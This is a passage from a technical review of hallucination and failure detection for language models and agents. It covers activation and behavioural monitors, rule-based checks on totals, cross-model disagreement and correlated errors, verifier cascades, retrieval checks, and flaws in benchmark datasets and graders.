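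Differences in error rates also cause problems for thresholds. *HalluScan* (2026) applied thresholds chosen on one subject to others, with error rates ranging from 93% of answers in science to 2.5% in common-sense questions. Thresholds chosen where errors were common scored an F1 of only 0.06 on the common-sense questions. But flagging every answer there would score about 0.05, so the low score partly reflects how rare the errors were.

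Even a well-fitted monitor raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif estimate that if 5% of runs failed, 25% of the alarms from a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate would be real. These figures imply that the monitor catches about 63% of failures, so in 1,000 runs it would raise about 32 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If only 1% of runs failed, 6% of alarms would be real.

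Refitting may not need many runs. Naagarajan and Streif's activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.842 with 21 successful reference runs and stayed above 0.8 with only five. But setting a threshold that allows 5% false alarms takes more than five runs, because so small a sample probably won't include any of the most unusual 5% of successful runs.

### Combining the two monitors

Dubey combined the echo-state and distance monitors with a logistic regression trained on labelled failures. On 1,002 injected failures, the two monitors overlapped as follows:

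| Which monitors caught the failure | Number of failures | Share the combination caught |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 372 | 100% |
| Echo-state only | 273 | 66% |
| Distance only | 57 | 79% |
| Neither | 300 | 1% |

Of the failures, 330 were caught by only one monitor, so combining the monitors could have helped. But these shares imply that the combination caught about 600 failures, fewer than the 645 that the echo-state monitor caught alone. The combination caught 45 of the failures that only the distance monitor had caught, but missed about 93 that only the echo-state monitor had caught.

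The combination avoids very poor results. Its AUROC averaged 0.826 across eight datasets, against 0.802 for the echo-state monitor and 0.807 for the distance monitor, each of which did badly on at least one dataset. On seven of the eight, however, it did no better than the best single monitor for that dataset, and its detection rate averaged 14 percentage points lower. The combination is a reasonable choice for an unfamiliar deployment, but someone with enough labelled failures to train it could also use them to find out which single monitor works better.

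On ATBench, an outside benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs, the echo-state monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and the distance monitor 0.457. Combining the two with equal weights performed worse than the echo-state monitor alone, with AUROCs of 0.438 to 0.463.

### Adding measurements of content

Both monitors missed the same 300 failures, and many corrupted tool results change what the agent reads without changing how it behaves. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of these results, including how much a result differs from the query, whether structured data is well formed, whether the characters look unusual, and whether a retrieved document shares relevant words with the question.

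Adding content measurements raised detection from 27% to 58% on 313 runs with corrupted content. The gain was largest on the 58 runs with garbled data, where the distance monitor had caught 7% and the echo-state monitor 14%, while the version with content measurements caught 90%. Detection of behavioural failures also rose, from 74% to 79%. The new measurements made no difference in some frameworks, where the injected corruption did not change the text of the results.

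For most of these errors, the monitors lacked a feature that was already available, but the size of the gain depends on how Dubey combined the measurements. The 58% comes from a version in which the content measurements can raise an alarm on their own, and Dubey gives no false-alarm rate for it. When all the measurements shared one false-alarm budget, detection rose only to 45%, which may be the fairer comparison. The added measurements also suit the kinds of corruption Dubey injected.

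Plausible wrong values remained undetectable. Suppose a hotel costs €90 a night, but a faulty tool returns €60. The result is well formed and relevant, and €60 is an ordinary price for a hotel. The agent uses it as it would use the correct price. As with the Yamamoto question, only outside information would reveal the error.

An agent's wrong beliefs can leave equally little trace in its behaviour. In one of Kumar and colleagues' cases, an agent edited a document according to a plan based on wrong assumptions about the required style. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. The same agent scored 0.99 when given the right content, and its behaviour showed no irregularity in either run. On ATBench, Dubey's monitor caught 51% of runs in which the agent exceeded its permissions, but only 3.8% of runs with inaccurate information.

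### Failures that nobody injected

Injected failures start abruptly, which suits a monitor that looks for change. To find more natural ones, Dubey ran an agent 30 times at a high sampling temperature, which makes its output more random. Eleven runs failed. The agent stopped without answering in seven, made up counts in three, and mixed retrieved material into an unsupported answer in one.

Monitors fitted earlier on healthy runs caught one of the three made-up counts. Their AUROC on this set was between 0.31 and 0.42, so they tended to rank healthy runs as more suspicious than failed ones. This may be because a run that stops early has little time to build up a high total. Fitting the reference on runs at the same temperature did not solve the problem, because the monitor then flagged 36% of healthy runs. A five-line program that checks whether the last step contains an answer caught all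 seven silent stops with no false alarms.

Dubey then planned a separate study of fabrication, fixing the analysis in advance and requiring at least ten hallucinations. Its 55 runs produced only two. All 175 runs without injected failures produced nine, and the agent had invented a figure to use as input in only two of those. The results suggest that the agents seldom invented figures on these tasks, but with so few cases, Dubey makes no claim about whether the monitor detects fabrication.

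### Checking figures against tool results

Dubey replaced statistical monitoring with fixed rules to detect fabricated figures and wrong sums. One check recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results. If a flight costs €220 and three nights in a hotel cost €90 each, a stated total of €510 fails because the sum is €490. Another check confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. These checks don't need healthy runs or a threshold.

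| Runs | Failures caught by recalculating totals | With the required-call check | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| New tasks, rules unchanged | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 |

On the original set, the behavioural monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs. The new tasks are the better test, since Dubey wrote the checks after examining failures in the original set. Without changes, the rules also caught all 110 failures on Llama 3.1 8B and flagged none of the ten successful runs. Ten runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a true rate of 26% would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

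The checks transfer well because arithmetic doesn't depend on the agent's model. But for each task, someone must specify which tool calls are required and how the total follows from their results, which is possible for a travel budget but not for most open questions. The checks also miss errors in the tool results. If the hotel tool wrongly returns €60, a total of €400 passes.

In runs designed to provoke fabrication, recalculating totals caught all 26 hallucinations. Another check requires every amount of money to match a tool result or a value calculated from several tool results. It caught only about half of the 11 runs in which the agent had invented an input. When there are enough results to combine, an invented amount can match one of the calculated values by chance.

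A caught failure can sometimes be repaired. Dubey returned 55 wrong runs to the last step that gathered facts and had the agent continue from there. Retrying alone fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%, which raised the overall share of successful runs from 52% to 73%. Giving the agent the check's findings, which often included the correct total, fixed 36%, although the difference from 45% could be due to chance.

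Where no fixed rule applies, a monitor can pass suspicious runs to a judge. Dubey first simulated this with a judge assumed to catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy runs. The system caught 82% as many failures as a judge that checks every step, with 8% as many calls. In a test on 161 prompts, a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy runs. When the simulation used these measured rates, the 82% fell to 43%.

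The real judge caught all 21 abrupt changes of goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted context. The monitor caught every case with corrupted context on the same dataset. Naagarajan and Streif's judge did worse, with an AUROC of 0.433. It read whole conversations between customers and service agents, but it could not inspect the final state of the airline's or shop's database, which determined whether a run succeeded.

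## Checking answers with other models and outside evidence

A language model can reach a wrong answer without writing a false equation. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) gave 1,319 school-level maths problems from GSM8K to LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards. The model got 72% of them wrong, and in 67.1% of those failures every equation was true. Results like this suggest the stronger claim that only information from outside the model can reveal a confident error.

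Hegde's first detector checks a written solution against itself and the question. It measures the share of equations that are true and checks whether the solution uses the numbers in the question, whether it computes the requested quantity, and whether each number has a source. A classifier trained on these checks and on the text had an AUROC of 0.741. But at the chosen threshold, it flagged solutions that correctly carried out a wrong plan less often than it flagged correct solutions (12% versus 18.3%).

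Some of the 67.1% are easier to detect. Wrong plans and misread questions, the two largest groups with sound arithmetic, made up 47.5% of failures in the training data. The rest probably include solutions that stopped early or did not address the question, which the classifier recognised easily.

### A wrong plan with correct arithmetic

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The model instead wrote

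16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41, 2 × 41 = 82

All four equations are true, but there is no reason to multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten. The solution uses every number in the question and ends with an amount of money, so the detector did not flag it.

Hegde then tested solutions by changing the question. A program replaces one number, recalculates the model's written steps with the new number, and gives the model the changed question. If the recalculated result differs from the model's new answer, the program rejects the solution.

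| Change to the question | Result of the written steps | Model's new answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises from $2 to $5 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Eggs rise from 16 to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

This test rejects the egg solution both times without using outside information. On the 847 problems where Hegde could evaluate it, the test rejected 81.4% of wrong plans and misreadings. A detector can therefore reveal some such errors without outside information. Hegde describes the first detector's failure as a limit of the evidence it used, "not an impossibility result for all reference-free verification".

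The test also rejected 45.5% of correct solutions, largely because the model is unreliable when it answers the changed questions. Both of its new answers about the eggs were also wrong. Passing the test is more informative than failing it, since 60.6% of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with 31.6% of all solutions tested.

The test misses a mistake that the model repeats on the changed question. If the model had again multiplied by the eggs eaten, it would have answered 205, and the wrong solution would have passed, just as a chart error passes when it commutes with the edit. The test missed 40 of the 180 wrong plans this way. Hegde did not measure the model's confidence, and a model this weak probably makes many varying errors, which this test catches most easily.

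The value of a flag also depends on the response to it. When the model retried the 540 problems that the first detector had flagged, it corrected 58 of 473 wrong answers but made 50 of 67 correct ones wrong. At those rates, retrying helps only if more than 85.9% of the flagged answers are wrong, and 87.6% were.

A more capable model could find the error in the egg problem without new facts, because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. Other errors require outside evidence to detect. Even a more capable model can't determine whether Dr. Yamamoto's study exists by reasoning alone.

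### When two models accept the same false claim

A second model exposes an error only if it does not make the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that independently judge whether claims are true. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

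p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 20% of false claims and another accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 2% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 2% + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 5.6%, so comparing their answers misses more than half of the better model's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read truth judgements from the activations of 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. The probes still did better than the models' own yes-or-no answers. Two probes both accepted a false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for two models when the researchers matched how often each said yes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models'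 answers.

Pairing models from different families helped surprisingly little. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation affects only the second term of the formula, so choosing a more accurate partner can help more than choosing a less closely related one. These experiments used fixed claims, and the researchers warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's writing.

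We can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answer. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is more than 72, they share an error whichever claim is false. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions accounted for 30–78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. In most other cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were wrong but consistent, like those of a model that always treats Sydney as Australia's capital.

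### How often models share errors

Multiple-choice tests make shared errors easy to count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

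Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models.

The researchers also graded models by comparing their answers with another model's. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any error it also made. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. A detector built this way would miss shared errors and flag some of a stronger model's correct answers as errors.

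In a small check on 46 GPQA questions, Ding found that models from different providers shared errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both missed, about twice as many as chance would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on six of the 12 they both missed, which could be chance.

Large panels of judges run into the same problem. According to a formula that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies to such panels, k judges with an average error correlation of φ are worth

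k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 sentence pairs, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

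All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. They all gave the correct label on another 290 pairs, so a unanimous verdict was wrong 9% of the time, compared with 28% for the majority vote overall. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable, but far less certain than they would be if the nine judges were independent. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

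### Using disagreement as a signal

The overlap leaves room for gains from cross-model comparison, which Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured directly. They score the similarity in meaning between pairs of answers and calculate two quantities:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

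cross-disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a set of models

Suppose a model always answers "Sydney", three of four other models always answer "Canberra", and the fourth also answers "Sydney". Self-disagreement is 0, but cross-disagreement is 0.75. If all four shared the misconception, cross-disagreement would be 0 as well.

The final score used by Hamidieh and colleagues equals cross-disagreement, which is how much a model's answers differ from another model's. They describe the score as self-disagreement plus a second term, but that term is cross-disagreement minus self-disagreement, so self-disagreement cancels out. The score can still detect errors that vary from one answer to the next, because answers that differ from each other can't all match another model's answers.

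The researchers compared two samples from each of five models with ten samples from a single model. The cross-model score raised average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gains were small on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. They attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but misconceptions that the models share would have the same effect. The method is also poorly suited to summaries, because two good summaries can differ.

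Another method takes less compute because the second model generates no text. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses the second model to compute the perplexity of the first model's answer, which is higher when the second model assigns the answer's tokens lower probabilities. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability. If the probability were 0.02 for a one-token answer, the perplexity would be 1/0.02 = 50. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, this perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy.

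Detection accuracy depends heavily on how the detector uses the second model. For pairs of models with a clear difference in accuracy, the second model's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.75 on MMLU, but prompting it to judge whether the answer was true gave only 0.52. A model that fails as a judge, as in the failures on unanswerable questions, may therefore still have the relevant knowledge. On GSM8K, having the second model solve the problem and comparing the answers worked much better than perplexity (0.90 against 0.62), but took more computation.

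The perplexity method failed on TriviaQA when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B, with an AUROC of 0.42. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to shared gaps in knowledge. Wording or answer length may also have contributed. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers scored 0.30 while its entropy scored 0.85, and shared gaps can't explain such a large difference between two signals from the same model.

### A language model and a clinical prediction model

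Even very different kinds of models can share errors. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 7B with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. They trained XGBoost on 8,000 hospital admissions, and both models predicted whether each of 300 other patients had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

For each patient, the researchers compared the five features that mattered most to each model's prediction. Qwen's list came from its own output, and XGBoost's came from SHAP, a standard attribution method. Their divergence score is 1 − τ, where τ is a rank correlation, so it is 0 for identical rankings and 2 for reversed ones.

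After seeing four example patients, Qwen was right 68.3% of the time but stated an average confidence of 93.7%. The researchers trained a second classifier to predict whether Qwen was right, using the divergence score, related measures, and the confidence of both Qwen and XGBoost. Calibration error fell from 0.254 to 0.080, but reporting 68.3% confidence for every patient would bring it close to zero without distinguishing one patient from another. The classifier's AUROC of 0.710 is better evidence that it can separate the patients Qwen got right from those it got wrong, although much of that ability may come from XGBoost's confidence.

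The simplest comparison, whether the two predictions differ, seems to work at least as well. The study's percentages imply these numbers of patients:

| | XGBoost right | XGBoost wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen right | 196 | 9 |
| Qwen wrong | 51 | 44 |

Flagging every disagreement would catch 51 of Qwen's 95 errors and flag 9 of its 205 correct predictions, for an AUROC of about 0.75. Both models were wrong on the other 44 patients, compared with about 17 if their errors had been independent. Some records probably don't contain enough information to predict the outcome, and a second model reading the same record can't supply what's missing.

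Dasula and colleagues also report that the accuracy gap between XGBoost and Qwen is largest where XGBoost is most confident, with XGBoost right 99.0% of the time and Qwen 64.8%. Qwen's accuracy was lowest, at 54.3%, on the 35 patients about whom XGBoost was least confident, although the paper says Qwen fails most where XGBoost is most confident.

### Errors that survive correction

Companies can save money with a cascade, in which a cheap model answers and a verifier either accepts the answer or passes the question to an expensive model. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a version that also retrains the cheap model on the corrected answers. Errors that the verifier accepts reach users and never become training examples.

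Let q₀ be the cheap model's initial error rate and β₀ the share of those errors that the verifier accepts. The researchers conjecture that repeated correction removes the rejected errors but leaves the accepted ones, so the error rate that users see settles near

q₀β₀

It can settle lower if learning from the rejected errors also happens to fix some accepted ones.

They tested this in a simulation where a simple classifier stands in for the cheap model and the verifier accepts everything in a fixed region covering 70% of inputs. With q₀ = 0.438 and β₀ = 0.764, the formula gives a product of about 0.334. After eight rounds, users saw an error rate of 0.249, well above zero but also well below the product. Verifiers that accepted more errors left higher final error rates.

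The researchers acknowledge that the design almost guarantees a lasting error rate. The simulation also only weakly supports their explanation for it. When the cheap model could train on all its errors, including those the faulty verifier would have accepted, its own error rate ended at 28.3% instead of 30.4%. Missing corrections therefore explain only about two percentage points of the error rate, and the cheap model's limited ability probably explains most of the rest.

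Experiments with real language models did not test the conjecture, because retraining made the cheap model worse. In one run on GSM8K, the true error rate among delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This supports the narrower conclusion that a verifier can't measure the errors it accepts, so someone has to check a sample of accepted answers independently.

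A stronger verifier missed far fewer errors. On hard maths problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of a seven-billion-parameter model's errors, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Rajput and colleagues argue that rejecting so many answers cancels out the saving, but even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39%.

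They also found that GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of errors from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% from one with 14 billion. They suggest that stronger models make subtler errors, but grading mistakes may also have contributed to the increase. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got about 67 of 300 school-level problems wrong, which is a lot. Some of those answers may have been right but in a format that the automatic grader didn't recognise, in which case GPT-4o mini was right to accept them.

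### Retrieval and lookup

An atlas can correct a misconception about Australia's capital even if every available model shares it. A retrieval-based detector checks an answer against such outside sources by splitting the answer into claims, searching for documents about each one, and deciding whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open. This works best for specific, recorded facts, such as dates, prices and whether a publication exists. In the rewording experiments by Kim, Gal and colleagues, outside knowledge corrected far more of the persistent errors than uncertainty signals did.

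Retrieval would help little with the egg problem, because the question already contains the facts and the error is in the reasoning. Finding a cited study also doesn't confirm that a model described the study's results correctly. A search for Dr. Yamamoto might find a different researcher with the same name.

When a search finds no support for a claim, how likely the claim is to be false depends on how well the sources cover the subject. In a made-up example, suppose 20% of claims are false, and a search finds support for 90% of true claims and, wrongly, for 5% of false ones. Then 19% of all claims are false and unsupported, and 8% are true and unsupported, so about 70% of unsupported claims are false. If the subject is obscure and the search finds support for only 30% of true claims, the share of all claims that are true but unsupported rises to 56%, and only about 25% of unsupported claims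 are false. In that case, most of the claims flagged by a detector that treats lack of support as contradiction would be true.

Old sources cause both misses and false alarms. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and restored the old name in 2022. A page from 2020 would support the outdated answer "Nur-Sultan" and contradict the correct answer "Astana". Checking the page's date helps only if the detector also treats the fact as one that can change.

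A source can also contain the same error as the answer, especially if the model learned the error from that source or read the source just before answering. In the second case, the check measures only whether the answer follows the source, so an answer based on the faulty €60 hotel price would pass. The detector also usually uses a language model to compare the claim with the source, and that model can misread either one.

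Searching more sources helps only if they are independent. Kohli's formula applies to documents as well as judges, so sources with a correlation of 1 provide only as much evidence as one source, however many there are. Ten websites that copied the same mistaken article would make an error look well supported without adding any evidence for it.

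## The datasets used to test coverage

A detector test covers only errors that occur in the dataset and that the grader recognises. A dataset of trivia questions doesn't test how a detector handles questions that have no answer. If the grader marks a correct reply as wrong, the test counts an error that a good detector should not flag.

### Six common datasets

Reference answers are in brackets.

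| Dataset | Sample item | How a reply gets its label | Errors it can test | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930? (Sinclair Lewis) | Comparison with the reference and listed alternatives | Wrong facts on quiz topics | Errors in long texts |
| PopQA | What is George Rankin's occupation? (politician) | Comparison with facts from the Wikidata database | Wrong facts about famous and obscure subjects | Errors of reasoning |
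| SimpleQA | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? (Michio Sugeno) | A judge compares it with one reference | Wrong facts on hard questions | Rare slips on easy questions |
| HotpotQA | Which magazine was started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*? (*Arthur's Magazine*) | Comparison with the reference | Failures to find or combine two facts | Answers to unanswerable questions |
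| HaluEval (question answering) | The same question, with a right and a wrong answer supplied | The dataset labels both answers in advance | Wrong answers that ChatGPT wrote on request | The tested model's own errors |
| SelfAware | Would you rather be shot into space or explore the deepest part of the sea? (no settled answer) | Whether the reply expresses uncertainty | Unhedged replies where no answer exists | False statements inside a hedged reply |

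When a detector is tested on questions from TriviaQA, PopQA, SimpleQA or HotpotQA, the errors come from the tested model's answers, so the mix of error types depends on the model. A strong model may make too few errors to study. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, calls TriviaQA saturated. If a model answers 95% of 1,000 questions correctly, there are only 50 errors to divide into types.

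SimpleQA's 4,326 questions are harder, so they produce more errors, but these may differ from the errors users encounter. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) draws its closed-book questions from topics that interest many users and keeps only those that are difficult for models. Every answer must appear in Wikipedia, and every fact must be permanent or tied to a date in the question. These rules make grading reliable, but they exclude errors in which a model gives an outdated answer, such as the old name of Kazakhstan's capital.

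The form of a question can also affect whether a model's errors look repeated. The HotpotQA sample has only one plausible wrong answer. If a model guesses wrongly three times, its answers match, so Darshan and colleagues' rule would count these guesses as a repeated error.

### Errors the model made and errors someone supplied

In HaluEval's version of the magazine question, the right answer is "Arthur's Magazine" and the wrong one is "First for Women was started first". Only the wrong answer is a full sentence, so a detector could use that difference to separate them. The tested model also processes a supplied wrong answer rather than generating its own, the same weakness as in Yeats and colleagues' experiment.

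Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested a probe on Llama 3.3 70B with HaluEval. The probe's AUROC was 0.96 on the dataset's supplied answers and 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. They also compared each answer's wording with the reference answer, without using the model, and this scored 0.98. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a detector in use has no reference answer. An older probe, SAPLMA, scored only 0.54 on the supplied answers, so not every probe benefits from them.

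Hussain and Kantarcioglu classed the errors in another dataset, RAGTruth, as natural. It contains answers that models wrote from supplied documents, with human labels for unsupported content. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. SAPLMA scored 0.46 in their tests, but 0.70 to 0.78 on the same dataset in OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, depending on the model.

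Much of this gap may be due to which models wrote the answers. RAGTruth's human labels are older than Llama 3.3 70B, so they must describe answers by other models. In OpenHalDet, each tested model wrote its own answers, and an automatic judge labelled them. The two studies therefore differ in both who wrote the answers and who labelled them, and a fair test would change one at a time.

The best result in *PARALLAX* on supposedly natural errors should also be read with caution. The paper's probes scored 0.91 on the HaluBench dataset, but the wording comparison alone scored 0.77.

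### What OpenHalDet standardises

Earlier detectors were tested on different models and tasks. Manakul and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on biographies written by GPT-3, while SAPLMA was tested on true and false statements with two smaller models. A difference between two published AUROCs could therefore come from the detectors, the models, the questions or the grading.

Li and colleagues gave all 16 detectors the same answers to score. Their procedure has five steps:

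1. Convert every item to a common format with fields for the task, instructions, context, question, options, acceptable answers and known wrong answers.
2. Have the tested model write one main answer and five extra samples, and store the token probabilities and activations.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini label the main answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, using the acceptable and known wrong answers.
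4. Remove abstentions and split the rest into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.
5. Run each detector on the stored data that its access tier allows, and calculate AUROC.

Here, the judge uses HaluEval's wrong answers only as a guide, so they no longer stand in for the model's own errors. The 17 datasets cover much more than question answering, but they don't include PopQA, SimpleQA or SelfAware.

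The table gives the best AUROC within each access tier for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Text only (4 scores) | Token probabilities (5 scores) | Activations (8 scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| School mathematics | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Science problems | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
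| Program code | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Tool calls | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These top detectors were picked after the results were known, and the activation tier had the most candidates. The tier averages show no such advantage, at 0.661, 0.665 and 0.659 on Llama 3.2 3B. Rankings also depend on the model. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.81 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B but 0.65 with Qwen3 8B.

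Results for separate datasets are more informative about blind spots. With Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity's detection score fell from 0.83 on TriviaQA to 0.56 on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, while SAPLMA's fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. We would expect this pattern if misconceptions produce more confident errors. The evidence is indirect, though, because Li and colleagues break down their results by task and dataset, not by whether the errors repeat or how confident the model was.

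Their scoring also hides reversed signals. They choose the direction of each score on the test set, so a detector that ranks correct answers as riskier than wrong ones still gets an AUROC above 0.5. GPT-4o's reversed P(True) scores on SelfAware would have looked useful under this scoring. Choosing the direction this way also inflates the AUROC of useless detectors on small datasets. The HumanEval programming test has only 33 answers, and the published scores fit a 10 to 23 split between the two labels. With that split, picking the better direction would give a random score an average AUROC of about 0.59.

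Using a shared judge also has a drawback, because GPT-4o-mini labels even computer programs by reading them, although running them against tests would normally be more reliable.

OpenHalDet covers Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters, and *PARALLAX* covers 12 open models with up to 72 billion. Neither includes a leading commercial model. Pawar and colleagues tested output signals on GPT-5.4, but outsiders normally can't test probes on such models. In 2024, GPT-4o and Claude both answered fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions correctly. These results don't provide a current hallucination rate, because the models are now old and the remaining replies included refusals as well as wrong answers.

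### Graders that compare words

Many detector studies label answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference in the same order. If they share m words, then P is m divided by the length of the reply, R is m divided by the length of the reference, and the score is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Researchers commonly count an answer as correct if F is at least 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how this fails.

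| Question | Reference | Reply | F | ROUGE-L label | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | Wrong | Correct |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | Wrong | Correct |
| How many episodes does season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* have? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Correct | Wrong |

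With a one-word reference, the ROUGE-L F-score of an n-word reply can't exceed 2/(n + 1), so every reply longer than five words is marked wrong. A detector can then do well by flagging long replies. Mistral 7B wrote long answers to Natural Questions, of which 7.8% were correct according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to a GPT-4o-mini judge. Reply length alone had an AUROC of 0.934 under the ROUGE-L labels and 0.634 under the judge's labels.

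The same change lowered perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The paper reports the drop as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score rather than the original one. For Llama 3.1 8B, which answered more briefly, the averages for perplexity and semantic entropy rose by about 0.01. The distortion therefore depends on the model's style, and it can change which detector looks best.

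The judge also makes mistakes. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed with about 74% of the judge's "wrong" labels, compared with 40% of ROUGE-L's. The researchers chose answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong too, and replaces the original dataset with 1,000 cleaned questions.

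Grading mistakes distort coverage results most where real errors are rare, as they are among confident answers. Suppose a model gives 800 confident answers, of which 40 are wrong. The grader marks all 40 as wrong, but also marks 5% of the 760 correct answers as wrong, adding 38 false errors. A detector flags 24 of the real errors and two of the false ones. Its true recall is 60%, but its measured recall is 26/78, or 33%. Of the 52 supposed errors it missed, 36 (69%) are correct answers.

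### Refusals

*The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, Chauhan's test on SelfAware counts it as a correct reply, and OpenHalDet excludes it. These choices matter because many detectors recognise expressed uncertainty more easily than confident errors. The seven uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues tested gave expressed uncertainty an average score of 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for errors that the model stated as fact.

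Refusals can make up a large share of the replies counted as hallucinations. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama refused 692 of 3,610 Natural Questions when its prompt included example answers. These refusals were about 27% of the supposed hallucinations. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.95 on refusals and 0.65 on wrong answers, its overall AUROC would be 0.27 × 0.95 + 0.73 × 0.65, or 0.73. If the model refused more often, the overall AUROC would rise even if the detector got no better at catching wrong answers.

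Kim and colleagues also reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

OpenHalDet excludes refusals, which gives a cleaner measure of how well detectors catch false statements. However, this also leaves out how often the model declined to answer, and users would notice those refusals.

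### Where human graders disagree

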